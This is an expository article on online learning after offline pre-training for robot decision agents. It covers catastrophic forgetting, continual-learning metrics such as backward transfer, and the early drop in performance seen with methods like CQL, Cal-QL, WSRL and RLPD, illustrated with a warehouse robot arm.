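# Online learning after offline pre-training: adaptation, forgetting and reliability in lifelong decision agents

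## Pre-training on logged data and learning afterwards: the basic ideas

Online learning after offline pre-training is a two-stage way of building AI systems that make decisions, such as robot controllers, game players and software agents. Engineers first train a neural network on a fixed log of past behaviour, then deploy it and let it keep learning from the results of its own actions. Training on the log is fairly safe and avoids the expense of collecting new data, while the later learning can fill gaps in the log and add skills that nobody recorded. But a neural network usually keeps all its skills in one shared set of weights, so training it on something new can damage what it could already do. Severe damage of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. It is still unclear whether an agent can keep adding skills over a long life without such losses, and whether the new skills work reliably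 outside the conditions of training.

Suppose human operators steer a warehouse robot arm by remote control for some months, moving boxes and bottles from bins to a conveyor, while a computer logs every camera image and movement. The company trains the arm's controller on this log and then lets the arm work alone, which it does reasonably well. Then the warehouse starts to stock rubber gaskets, then coiled hoses, then bolts in loose plastic bags, none of which appear in the log.

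### States, rewards, policies and critics

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from logs, describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s and receives a reward r, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. For the arm, the state is the position of its joints and of everything in the bins. The arm receives only camera images of this state, which textbooks call observations. An action is a small movement of the gripper. The reward could be 1 when a part lands on the conveyor and 0 at every other step.

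The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. The policy, here the neural network, gives each action a probability in each state. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Many methods train another network next to the policy, the critic or Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A consistent critic has to satisfy a recursion:

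Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of Q at the next state and next action)

This equation makes it possible to train a critic on single recorded steps. The program adjusts the network to shrink the gap between the left and right sides, then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic scores highly. But the right side includes the critic's own estimate for the next step, so an error in its estimate for one state can spread to others.

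Algorithms also differ in which experience they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm learns only from actions the current policy has just taken. It collects new attempts, makes the better-than-average ones more likely, and discards the data. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from the actions of earlier or different policies, so it can keep old experience in a replay buffer and use it many times.

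### Learning from a log, and what the log leaves out

The simplest way to pre-train the arm is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. For every recorded state, training raises the probability of the action the operator took. This needs no rewards, but it copies unskilled operators as closely as skilled ones. Offline reinforcement learning also learns from a fixed log, but uses the recorded rewards too. The aim is to find the best policy the data can support, which may be better than anything the operators did, for instance by joining a good grasp from one recording to a quick placement from another. Levine and colleagues point out that one could in principle run any off-policy algorithm this way, by filling the replay buffer with the log and collecting no more data. In practice, many such algorithms do badly without fresh interaction.

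One reason is lack of coverage. If no recording shows how to pick up a coiled hose, an agent cannot learn how from the log, however much computation it uses.

A less obvious problem would arise even on boxes, and even if every operator were perfect. Suppose the cloned policy grips a box slightly off centre and the box tilts. The operators rarely tilted boxes, so the log contains few examples of tilted ones, and the policy's next movement is more likely to be wrong, which leads to an even less familiar state. Levine and colleagues quantify this effect using 2011 results by Ross and co-workers. Let ε be the cloned policy's error rate on states like those in the log, and H the number of steps in an episode. The best possible upper bound on the expected number of mistakes is then C + H²ε, where C is a constant. The H is squared because the policy may enter unfamiliar states at any of the H steps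 and may go on making mistakes for the rest of the episode. If the learner also gathers the states that its own policy visits, and an expert marks the right action in each, the bound improves to C + Hε. For an episode of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the term that grows with episode length is 40 mistakes in the first case and 0.2 in the second. These are worst-case bounds, and a warehouse arm learning from rewards has no expert to mark its actions, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but the argument for learning from the states that the policy itself visits still applies.

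In offline reinforcement learning, the critic must also estimate the value of actions that nobody tried, because the policy can't do better than the operators without doing something they didn't do. Some of those estimates will be too high by chance, and a policy trained to maximize estimated value will tend to choose the overestimated actions.

### Getting better at an old task, and learning new ones

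"Learning after pre-training" covers two situations that are easily confused. The company may want the arm to get better at boxes and bottles, the job it was pre-trained for. Researchers usually call this offline-to-online reinforcement learning. Or the company may want the arm to learn gaskets, then hoses, then bagged bolts, and still handle each of the earlier parts at the end. Researchers usually call this continual or lifelong learning.

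Evidence about learning a single task doesn't automatically transfer to learning a sequence of tasks. When the task stays the same, the old log is still relevant and often available, and a single success rate can describe the outcome. With a sequence of tasks, an agent can do well on the current one while its performance on earlier ones declines unnoticed. The usual rules are also stricter. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot policies that learn several tasks in turn, fixes an order that the agent cannot influence and cuts off both the data and the environments of earlier tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of 130 simulated robot tasks, also withholds full access to earlier tasks, but its agents learn from 50 human demonstrations per task and not from rewards. The LIBERO paper gives the example of a robot that could once fetch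 juice from a fridge but fails after learning other things. The robot may have lost a fact, such as where the fridge is, or a skill, such as how to open the door, and the failure looks much the same from outside in either case.

Forgetting can be a problem even when the task stays the same. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) treats this case as a continual learning problem and defines formal scores for stability (keeping earlier performance) and plasticity (improving on it). The paper's reason is that the data change even though the world does not. The arm's log holds months of work by skilled people on every shelf, but its first morning alone yields only a narrow set of its own attempts, including its mistakes. If most of that morning's orders are for bottles, nearly every update fits the network to bottles, and little in the new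 data preserves its ability to handle boxes. The critic also has to judge movements unlike any in the log. Both effects can make the arm worse at the job it is practising.

### Decision Transformers, vision-language-action models and LoRA

Some pre-trained decision models have no critic. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) instead treats behaviour as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. Each recorded episode becomes a repeating pattern of return-to-go (the total reward still to come), state and action, and a transformer learns to predict the actions. The user then specifies a return, say 1 for success, and the model produces the kind of action that went with such returns in the log. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the requested return. In a small demonstration on a graph, a model trained only on random walks could produce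 shortest paths. Chen, Lu and colleagues trained their models on fixed logs, and tuning such a model online requires additional methods.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction ("put the gasket on the conveyor") and outputs movements. *RT-2* (2023), from Google DeepMind, describes an influential way to build one. Its developers took large models pre-trained on images and text from the web and trained them further on data that included robot recordings, hoping to give the robot some of the web's general knowledge. They wrote each robot action as text tokens so that the same network could produce it. Many later VLAs output a short run of movements at a time, and *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Huihan Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this design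 in its general definition of a VLA. Pre-training on the robot data is typically behavioural cloning, so it has the same weaknesses as cloning.

These models can have billions of weights, and retraining all of them for every new part is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation for language models, and robotics has taken it up. For each chosen weight matrix W0, of size d × k, training freezes W0 and learns only an addition to it:

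W = W0 + BA

Here B has size d × r and A has size r × k, with the rank r much smaller than d and k. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, B and A together have about 262,000, or one sixty-fourth as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. After training, one can add BA to W0, so the model runs as fast as the original.

The robot can still forget even though W0 never changes during training, because it acts on the sum W0 + BA. A large enough BA can spoil a behaviour that W0 alone would produce. If the company trains the same B and A on gaskets and then on hoses, the hose training also alters the numbers that store the gasket skill. Keeping a separate pair for each part avoids this, but requires extra storage and knowing which pair to load.

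### Measuring gains and losses

The standard bookkeeping goes back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, who worked on image classification. After the learner finishes each task, one tests it on all the tasks and writes the scores in a row of a table. Suppose the warehouse arm learns its three new parts in order and achieves these success rates:

| | Gaskets (task 1) | Hoses (task 2) | Bagged bolts (task 3) |
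|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After task 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Average success is the mean of the last row: (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.73.

Negative backward transfer (NBT) measures forgetting. The arm scored 0.90 on gaskets when it had just learned them. Its gasket score was 0.20 lower than that after it learned hoses and 0.30 lower after it learned bolts, an average drop of 0.25. Its hose score dropped by 0.05 after it learned bolts. The NBT is the mean of 0.25 and 0.05, which is 0.15. An NBT of zero would mean no forgetting on average, and a negative value would mean that later training had improved the earlier skills.

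Papers compute NBT differently. The calculation above, like those of Liu, Zhu and colleagues and Huihan Liu and colleagues, averages over every later stage and leaves out the last task, since no later training could have lowered its score. Counting that task as a zero would lower the result from 0.15 to 0.10. Hu, Shim and colleagues compare each task's first score only with its score at the end, which gives drops of 0.30 and 0.05 and an NBT of 0.175. Their measure is Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer with the sign reversed. Because the same arm can get any of these three values, small differences between papers may come only from the formula.

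Forward transfer is worse in this respect, because papers use the name for different quantities. Hu, Shim and colleagues define it as the change in success on a task before the agent has trained on that task, averaged over all tasks but the first. If the arm managed hoses 20% of the time at the outset and 30% after learning gaskets, the gasket training contributed 0.10. In *LIBERO*, forward transfer is the success rate on the new task averaged over eleven checkpoints during training on that task, so it mostly reflects how fast and how well the agent learns.

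Zero-shot success is the success rate on tasks that the agent never trains on during adaptation. Hu, Shim and colleagues added it to the usual measures because forward transfer depends heavily on the order of the tasks, and because a VLA already has abilities that the training tasks may not use. In one of their set-ups, the robot trains on five ways of finding a bowl and putting it on a plate, and is then tested on five others. A warehouse could similarly hold back some tasks for testing, such as those involving springs.

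Of these metrics, NBT most needs to be read alongside the others. An arm whose weights never change, and which succeeds with every new part 20% of the time, has an NBT of exactly zero because it learns nothing that it could forget. The arm in the table has a worse NBT, 0.15, but its final average is 0.73, compared with 0.20 for the arm that never learns. An agent gradually losing its ability to learn, a condition called plasticity loss, could score well on NBT for the same reason.

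Real experiments show milder versions of this. Huihan Liu and colleagues trained a VLA called Pi0 on sequences of tasks, replaying some old data, once from its pre-trained weights and once from scratch. Averaged over three suites of tasks, NBT was −0.039 for the from-scratch version and −0.032 for the pre-trained one, so the from-scratch version did very slightly better on forgetting. But its success rate was 0.655, compared with 0.863 for the pre-trained version. Hu, Shim and colleagues compared plain training on one task after another with elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On their bowl-placing tasks, NBT was 0.3 percentage points for plain training and 0.7 for elastic weight consolidation, a difference well within the noise. Yet average success rose from 56.9% to 81.2% with plain training and to only 66.1% with elastic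 weight consolidation.

NBT is also misleading when agents forget everything. An agent whose score falls from 0.90 to zero gets an NBT of 0.90, while one that falls from 0.30 to zero gets 0.30. Huihan Liu and colleagues found this when they let their agents replay only 0.2% of the old data. All the policies forgot almost completely, so NBT mainly reflected how good each had been beforehand. They suggest a normalised version for such cases. Reporting the score at the time of learning next to the final score would give much of the same information and be easier to read.

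### Where the ideas came from

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition sums involving one, then on sums involving two. Learning the second set made it abruptly forget the first, whereas people in comparable memory experiments forget gradually. Roger Ratcliff found the same kind of loss in networks of various types and sizes. Robert French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, says that McCloskey and Cohen's paper and Ratcliff's are generally credited with bringing the problem to the field's attention.

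In robotics, Thrun and Mitchell (1995) argued in *Lifelong Robot Learning* that robots could learn complicated jobs in a reasonable time only by carrying knowledge over from one task to the next. They tested two ways of doing so on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, which learned to navigate unknown indoor spaces and to find and fetch objects. Learning from fixed logs had a separate literature, which for years called it "batch" reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues chose "offline" in 2020 because a "batch" can also mean one set of data in an algorithm that goes on to collect more.

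Researchers have also long hoped that pre-training might itself protect against forgetting. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a 1993 conference paper, describes how Phil Hetherington first trained a network on many items similar to those it would later learn in sequence, as a way to eliminate the interference. But thirty years later, Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that basic supervised pre-training could make their small robot policies worse at the lifelong learning that followed. Pre-training did help the far larger models that Huihan Liu and colleagues tested in 2026, provided that the models could replay a little of the old data.

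## The first online updates and the drop in performance

A pre-trained agent often gets worse as soon as it starts learning from its own actions, even when the task is the same as in its pre-training data. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024), Zhou, Peng and colleagues pre-trained a simulated robot arm on a series of kitchen tasks, discarded the pre-training data and continued training online. With two standard offline methods, the arm's success rate fell almost to zero at the start of online training and did not recover. They call a drop "unlearning" when the agent may still recover, and "forgetting" when the damage makes recovery nearly impossible.

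Unlearning can also be slow. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 24 runs in which agents took a median of 12,000 online steps to return to their starting performance. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps and all 24 within 38,000. For a warehouse arm that makes ten movements a second, 12,000 steps would mean twenty minutes of performing worse than it did on delivery. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period, or delaying aggressive updates.

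### Why pessimism backfires online

A policy trained on a log drifts towards actions that the critic overrates, so many offline methods make the critic deliberately pessimistic about actions missing from the log. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), on which several of the methods below build, adds a penalty to the critic's usual training loss:

penalty = α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

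Reducing this penalty lowers the estimates for actions that the policy would choose and raises those for actions in the log, and the constant α sets the strength of this effect. The estimates for logged actions can still end up too low, because a network gives similar actions similar values and because each estimate includes the pessimistic estimate for the next step. This does little harm offline as long as the logged action still has the highest estimate, since the policy only needs the right ranking. The errors start to matter when real returns arrive and correct some estimates before others.

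Suppose the warehouse arm can grip a box from above or from the side. The operators always gripped it from above, which earns an average return of 0.6. The side grip, which nobody recorded, earns 0.3.

| | True value | Estimate after pre-training | Estimate after a few side grips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip from above (logged) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grip from the side (unfamiliar) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

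After pre-training, the critic ranks the two grips correctly but underestimates both, and the arm grips from above. Online, the arm tries the side grip a few times and earns 0.3. The critic corrects its estimate for the side grip, which now exceeds its estimate for the top grip, so the policy switches. The return falls from 0.6 to 0.3, although the critic has become more accurate. The arm recovers only when it has tried the top grip often enough to raise that estimate above 0.3, and it now tries the top grip less often because the policy favours the side grip.

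With only two actions and immediate rewards, this would happen only through bad luck, since the arm uses the old grip most of the time and should correct that estimate first. It is more likely in real tasks, where a gripper can move in countless slightly different ways and only one of them needs a higher estimate than the old grip. When the reward comes many steps later, corrections also have to spread back from later states, which happens unevenly.

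Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) proposed this explanation in *Cal-QL* after watching CQL agents learn a simulated pick-and-place task. Pre-training left the critic's average estimate far below the true value. The estimates jumped when online training began, and the agent's success rate recovered while they moved to the right scale. The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Zhou and colleagues found that the estimates can also get worse before they get better. Suppose the arm grips from above and the box ends up tilted, in a position that the log hardly covers. The true value is still 0.6, but the pessimistic critic estimates it at 0.05. The grip earned no reward, so its training target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and the next updates lower its estimate from 0.2 towards 0.05. The lower estimate then enters the targets for earlier steps. Zhou and colleagues call this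 a downward spiral. In their runs the critic eventually recovered, but by then the policy had lost its pre-trained skill.

### Calibrated values

Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning) limits this pessimism by requiring the critic's estimate for the learned policy to be at least as high as the true value of a reference policy in the same state. Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour recorded in the log as the reference, because its value is easy to obtain by adding up the rewards that followed each recorded state. The method changes one line of CQL's code, replacing Q(s, a) in the penalty with max(Q(s, a), V(s)) for the policy's actions, where V(s) is the reference value. Once an estimate falls below V(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty, so the penalty stops pushing it down.

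If the operators averaged 0.5 with this box, a calibrated critic rates the grip from above at 0.5 or more. Correcting the side grip's value to 0.3 then leaves the grip from above ranked first, so the arm keeps using it. But calibration protects only against actions worse than the reference, which here is the operators' average. If clumsier operators had averaged 0.25, the critic could rate the grip from above as low as 0.25, and the side grip could still rank above it.

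The paper's theory makes the same point with regret, the gap between the best possible return and what the agent gets:

regret = (best possible value − critic's highest estimate) + (critic's highest estimate − value of the current policy)

Pessimism keeps the second bracket small, since the critic's estimate rarely exceeds the policy's actual value, but it can make the first large. In the example, after the switch, the first bracket is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the second is zero, so the arm loses 0.3 per attempt. With a floor of 0.5, the first bracket cannot exceed 0.1, and a better reference policy tightens this limit.

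Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 simulated tasks, in which a four-legged robot walks through mazes, an arm works in a kitchen or moves a ball to a bowl, and a robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or moves a ball. They kept some of the log in the training data throughout. Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 before online training to 90 after it, out of a possible 100, while plain CQL's rose from 42 to 71. Average regret, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, was 0.22 for Cal-QL and 0.41 for CQL. The largest difference was on the pen task, where CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99.

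How much calibration helps depends on the log. On a maze task whose log covered many routes, CQL's estimates were on about the right scale, and CQL and Cal-QL did equally well. Nakamoto and colleagues also built a narrow log with a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. With this log, CQL's success rate dropped when online training began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. A warehouse log made by careful operators, who do each job in much the same way, is probably closer to the narrow one.

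### Collecting data before the first update

Cal-QL relies on the log during online training. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, the performance of Cal-QL agents also dropped, and although they recovered on the kitchen task, they hardly improved on their starting level. As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose Warm-Start RL (WSRL), which delays learning slightly. For the first 5,000 steps, the pre-trained policy acts with its weights frozen, and the program stores the resulting experience in an initially empty replay buffer. An ordinary online algorithm with no pessimism then starts training from the pre-trained policy and critic, updating the critic four times per step.

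The warm-up data come from states the agent will visit, but they still resemble the log closely enough for the critic's estimates to be reasonable. The first training targets are therefore less pessimistic and don't start a downward spiral in its estimates. In a maze task that Zhou and colleagues examined, the critic's estimates stayed stable with the warm-up and fell too low without it.

Without the log, WSRL beat the other methods overall on seven simulated tasks, although one matched it on the robot-hand tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tried it on a real arm that had to fit a plastic block with pegs into a frame. After pre-training on about 17,000 recorded steps, the arm succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. Another method, which started without pre-training but with the same recordings in its buffer, had no successes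 after 50 minutes.

The benefit of the warm-up depends on which data it adds to the buffer. Filling the buffer with random actions helped little, so having more data before the first update isn't enough. Using 5,000 random steps from the log worked about as well as the warm-up on the robot-hand tasks but much worse in the mazes, probably because most of the recorded routes were irrelevant to the goal. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes led to unstable training, and one of 20,000 steps slowed improvement on one kitchen task.

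The performance of WSRL agents still dips after the warm-up, but it recovers faster. Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the dip by training only the critic for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps, but performance fell anyway once the policy started to change. They argue that without the logged data, no method can avoid a dip in every environment, because in some tasks a tiny change in action greatly changes the reward.

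### Preparing a second critic

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, leave the old critic in place and add a new one. The pre-trained policy, again frozen, collects 25,000 steps. The new critic then trains on both these steps and the log. Its loss has two parts, the error on logged data and the error on fresh data after a trial update on logged data, which favours weights that can adapt quickly. After this, all the networks learn together, and the policy maximises a weighted average:

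(1 − κ) × old critic's estimate + κ × new critic's estimate

In the maze tasks, the new critic's weight κ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the old critic has more influence on the first updates and the new one gradually takes over. When the log consists of random behaviour, the old critic is of little use, so the new one gets most of the weight from the start.

Shin and colleagues report that adding this step improved the algorithms' performance by an average of 30%, with 300,000 online steps for every method. The total score on the six mazes rose from 465.7 to 565.3, compared with 503.4 for Cal-QL. The preparation seems to be necessary, since a randomly initialised second critic did worse in the locomotion tasks. The gradual handover also seems to be necessary, since a fixed κ of 0.5 scored 59.2 on one of the two largest mazes, compared with 78.2 for the schedule.

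Cal-QL scored about zero on four robot-hand tasks in the same paper, although Nakamoto and colleagues had reported scores above 90 for it on different robot-hand tasks and logs. Shin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the poor quality of their own logs. A method's rank in one of these papers is weak evidence of how well it will do on another log.

### Whether the critic needs pre-training at all

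All these methods try to keep something useful from the pre-trained critic. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether pre-training the critic was worthwhile. They used six simulated manipulation tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, fitting a nut onto a square peg, arranging cubes, handling several objects in a scene, and solving a puzzle by pressing buttons. For each task, they trained a policy by imitation on between 10 and 100 demonstrations. They then trained this policy online twice, once with a critic pre-trained on the logged data and once with a randomly initialized one.

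The pre-trained critic helped little or not at all, and on several tasks the agent did worse with it. Where the agent did better at first with the pre-trained critic, the random critic caught up. The result was the same with 20 critic updates per step instead of one, and with a second learning algorithm. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences mean little, but a large advantage would have been hard to miss across six tasks.

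Dong and colleagues' explanation is that the two stages need different critics. Pre-training estimates the return after an action if the agent then follows the pre-trained policy, whereas online learning eventually needs the return if the agent then follows a much better policy. To test this, they trained ten reference critics alongside expert agents that solved the task nearly every time. They paired an expert agent's action with the pre-trained policy's action in the same state, and measured preference accuracy, the fraction of pairs in which a critic gave the expert's action the higher value.

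Dong and colleagues pre-trained the critic under favorable conditions, with a starting policy that already succeeded almost every time and training that ran until the critic stopped changing. Its choices still differed slightly from those of the critics learned online. They then tried three ways of improving the policy offline while the critic trained, so that the critic would learn about a policy closer to the final one. None raised preference accuracy or the success rate after online training.

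Dong and colleagues had more success with better data. A single imitation policy tends to do nearly the same thing each time it reaches a given state, so a critic trained on its attempts learns how good the state is but hardly anything about which action is better. They therefore trained several extra policies on the same demonstrations, let each one act, and put all the results in the replay buffer before online learning began. With no extra policies, this is a warm-up like that of WSRL. Online performance was on average 1.26 times as high as with the pre-trained critic. More policies generally helped even when the total number of attempts stayed the same, and five extra policies did best. However, the method requires running several untested policies on the robot.

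This result conflicts with Cal-QL less than it appears to, because the two papers mostly address different questions. Nakamoto and colleagues showed that a calibrated critic is a better starting point than an overly pessimistic one. Dong and colleagues trained their critic without any pessimism, so it had no artificially low estimates for calibration to correct. They didn't test Cal-QL. Their policy came from imitation and was identical in both conditions, whereas in Cal-QL the critic shapes the policy throughout pre-training, so a random critic would also change the policy.

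The log also stayed available during online training. Half of every batch came from it, so the random critic began to learn from the recordings at its first update. Dong and colleagues in effect compared training on the log beforehand with training on it during online learning, so it isn't surprising that the difference soon disappeared. Their result is less informative about an agent that can't use its log once online training begins.

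Zhou and colleagues, working without the log, found that starting from the pre-trained critic sped up learning in the mazes but brought no extra benefit in some other domains. They think this is because the maze logs have much broader coverage. Dong and colleagues studied manipulation with a few dozen demonstrations per task, which is more like the domains where the critic did not help. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) also ran WSRL and PORL without the log on six tasks. PORL keeps only the pre-trained policy and learns a critic from scratch. Average final success was 0.84 for WSRL and 0.79 for PORL, and each did better on three of the tasks. The two methods differ in other ways too, but PORL should have done much worse if a pre-trained critic were essential.

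Pre-training the critic seems worthwhile when the log covers many situations, or when the offline method needs a critic to produce the policy. For a policy trained by imitation, as most vision-language-action models are, the case for pre-training a critic is weak as long as the log remains in use.

### Drops that a better critic does not prevent

Cho and colleagues also tested the standard remedies in a harder setting, without the log. They varied the length of the warm-up, the number of critic updates per step and the strength of Cal-QL's penalty. Each change helped in some cases, but none reliably prevented the early collapse across four tasks. They then penalised the critic directly for moving away from its pre-trained estimates, which slowed its changes but did not prevent the collapse. Keeping the policy itself near its pre-trained behaviour at first and gradually relaxing this constraint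 did help, at least when the pre-trained policy was good enough to be worth preserving.

Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found another problem with the policy. Some methods continue behaviour cloning during online training. Once the offline data is no longer available, the agent can only clone its own recent and fairly narrow experience, which quickly erases what it learned in pre-training.

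de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, looked at the network's weights. They took an agent before and after online training and measured the return at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. In tasks where performance had dropped, the return fell along the way and rose again, as if the two solutions were hills with a valley between them. These drops occurred even with a 5,000-step warm-up and half of each batch from the log, and a much larger log did not cure them. Real training need not follow a straight line, as de Lara and Shkurti acknowledge. The valley is also compatible with the other explanations, because pessimistic training may be what puts the agent on the wrong hill. Their own method shapes the critic during pre-training so that its estimates rise towards the actions that are likely in the log. Agents trained this way went online without a drop in all six tasks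 tested, and in four of them regret was 34–58% lower than with the best alternative.

### Recognising the drop and choosing a remedy

The clearest sign of the drop in performance is a success rate that falls soon after the first update, but an engineer who tests the agent only every 50,000 steps can miss it entirely. To see it, Zhou and colleagues tested every 2,000 steps over the first 50,000. Cho and colleagues measure the drop as the starting success rate minus the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps. They report it separately from the final score, and a method can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on the other.

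The training loss on new data can be misleading. In the failing runs that Zhou and colleagues examined, the critic's error on new data stayed small while its error on the log grew and its estimates there drifted far from their earlier values. Anyone who plans to discard the log should keep a small sample of it and plot the critic's error and average estimate on that sample. If the estimates jump or sink at the switch, pessimism is the likely cause. These curves are better for diagnosis than for early warning. Cho and colleagues tried several critic-based measures, including how sharply the critic's estimates changed between updates, and none reliably predicted a collapse, so the decision to go back to the old policy should rest on the success rate.

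It is worth checking that the pre-trained policy succeeds reasonably often before trying any remedy. When Zhou and colleagues pre-trained a policy to move a ball with a robot hand, its success rate was near zero, and WSRL could not improve it. An agent like that needs better data or more exploration.

If the policy is good, keeping a frozen copy and running a warm-up of about 5,000 steps are the precautions that take the least effort, and the warm-up also gives a baseline success rate for later comparison. If the agent has a pessimistic critic and a narrow log, calibration should come next, since it takes one line of code, although it means repeating the pre-training. If the policy came from imitation and the log is still available, a randomly initialised critic is a reasonable default, and time on the robot is better spent on varied attempts than on pre-training the critic. If the success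 rate still collapses, tuning the critic further is unlikely to help much, and it is better to limit how fast the policy can move away from its pre-trained behaviour.

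## Keeping the logged data, the pre-trained policy or both

Offline pre-training leaves an engineer with a log of data and the networks trained on it, and published results conflict on which is worth keeping for online training. Li and colleagues begin with two simulated tasks. They compare WSRL, which discards the log and continues from the pre-trained networks, with RLPD, which keeps the log and starts from random weights. WSRL did far better at getting a four-legged robot through a large maze, but RLPD did far better at getting a robot hand to carry a ball to a target.

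### How RLPD uses the log

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which keeps the logged data but has no pre-training stage. The agent starts with random weights and an empty replay buffer, so it acts badly at first. Half of every training batch comes from the log and half from the agent's own experience, regardless of the log's size.

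An alternative is to put the whole log into the replay buffer and sample from the mixture. With a log of a million steps, an agent that has acted for 10,000 steps would then draw only about 1% of each batch from its own experience. Ball and colleagues found that agents trained this way on large, mediocre logs improved at first and then stalled. If the log instead holds only a few good demonstrations, they soon become a tiny share of each batch as the agent adds its own failures to the buffer. Keeping the proportion fixed matters more than its exact value. Taking 25% from the log gave a slightly better final result on one walking task, but learning was slower and less consistent on tasks with rare rewards.

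Half-and-half sampling doesn't work reliably by itself, because the critic can still greatly overrate actions outside the data. RLPD adds layer normalisation to the critic, which rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size. The critic's estimate then can't exceed the size of its last layer's weights, even for actions far from the data. RLPD also trains ten critics together and can update them many times per step. In one test on the robot-hand tasks, Ball and colleagues cut the log from 500 recordings to the 22 made by human experts. RLPD still beat the best earlier results, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the tasks.

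*SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm. WSRL beat SERL in the peg-fitting experiment by Zhou and colleagues, so the conflict between RLPD and WSRL also appears on real robots.

### Stability, plasticity and the stronger prior

Li and colleagues look for the explanation in two numbers that an engineer can measure before online training: the average return of the pre-trained policy, and the average return of the episodes in the log. The larger of the two is the baseline. They then define two scores for the online run:

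stability = lowest return during the run − baseline

plasticity = highest return during the run − lowest return during the run

Stability is zero at best, and a negative value shows how far performance fell below the baseline. Suppose the warehouse arm's policy earns 50 points on average and the recorded episodes earned 30, so the baseline is 50. During online training the arm's return drops to 35 and later climbs to 80. Its stability is −15 and its plasticity is 45, and the best return is the sum of the three parts:

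80 = 50 − 15 + 45

The sum holds for every possible run because the baseline and the lowest return both cancel out, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. The plasticity score can also be misleading, because it does not depend on whether the highest return came before or after the lowest. An arm that starts at 50 and collapses permanently to zero gets a plasticity of 50, although it has learned nothing.

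The testable claim is that what online training should preserve depends on how the pre-trained policy's returns compare with those in the logged data. If the policy's returns are clearly higher, training should stay close to the policy. If they are clearly lower, training should keep using the logged data. If the two are about equal, the choice shouldn't matter much. Li and colleagues call these the superior, inferior and comparable regimes.

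The rule explains the opening puzzle. In the maze, only about a tenth of the recorded walks reach the goal, so the log's average return is 0.105, while the policy that Cal-QL learned from it scores 0.247. On the ball task, all 36 recordings are successful, so the log's average is 1.0, but the pre-trained policy scores 0.01, and an agent that discards the log is left with almost nothing.

### Testing the rule

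To test the rule more widely, Li and colleagues used 21 combinations of dataset and task from a standard benchmark, covering walking, mazes, robot hands and a kitchen. They pre-trained on each combination separately with Cal-QL, ReBRAC (an offline method that penalises actions far from the logged ones) and behavioural cloning. This gave 63 settings, and they ran each one ten times.

In every setting, they tested two methods that stay close to the pre-trained policy, one with a 5,000-step warm-up like WSRL's and one that kept the offline algorithm's penalty during online training. They also tested two methods that use the log through half-and-half sampling, one starting from the pre-trained weights and the other from random weights. They then compared the better method from each pair, in most cases after 500,000 online steps. They counted the policy and the log as comparable if their returns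 differed by less than 0.05.

| Result of online training | Policy stronger (32 settings) | About equal (8) | Log stronger (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying close to the policy was better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Using the log was better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule predicted 45 of the 63 outcomes correctly. Another 15 were near misses, where the rule predicted a difference and there was none, or the reverse. Only 3 were the opposite of the prediction. Always predicting that the policy would win would have been correct 27 times. In the 46 settings where one prior was clearly stronger and one approach clearly won, the rule predicted the winner in 43.

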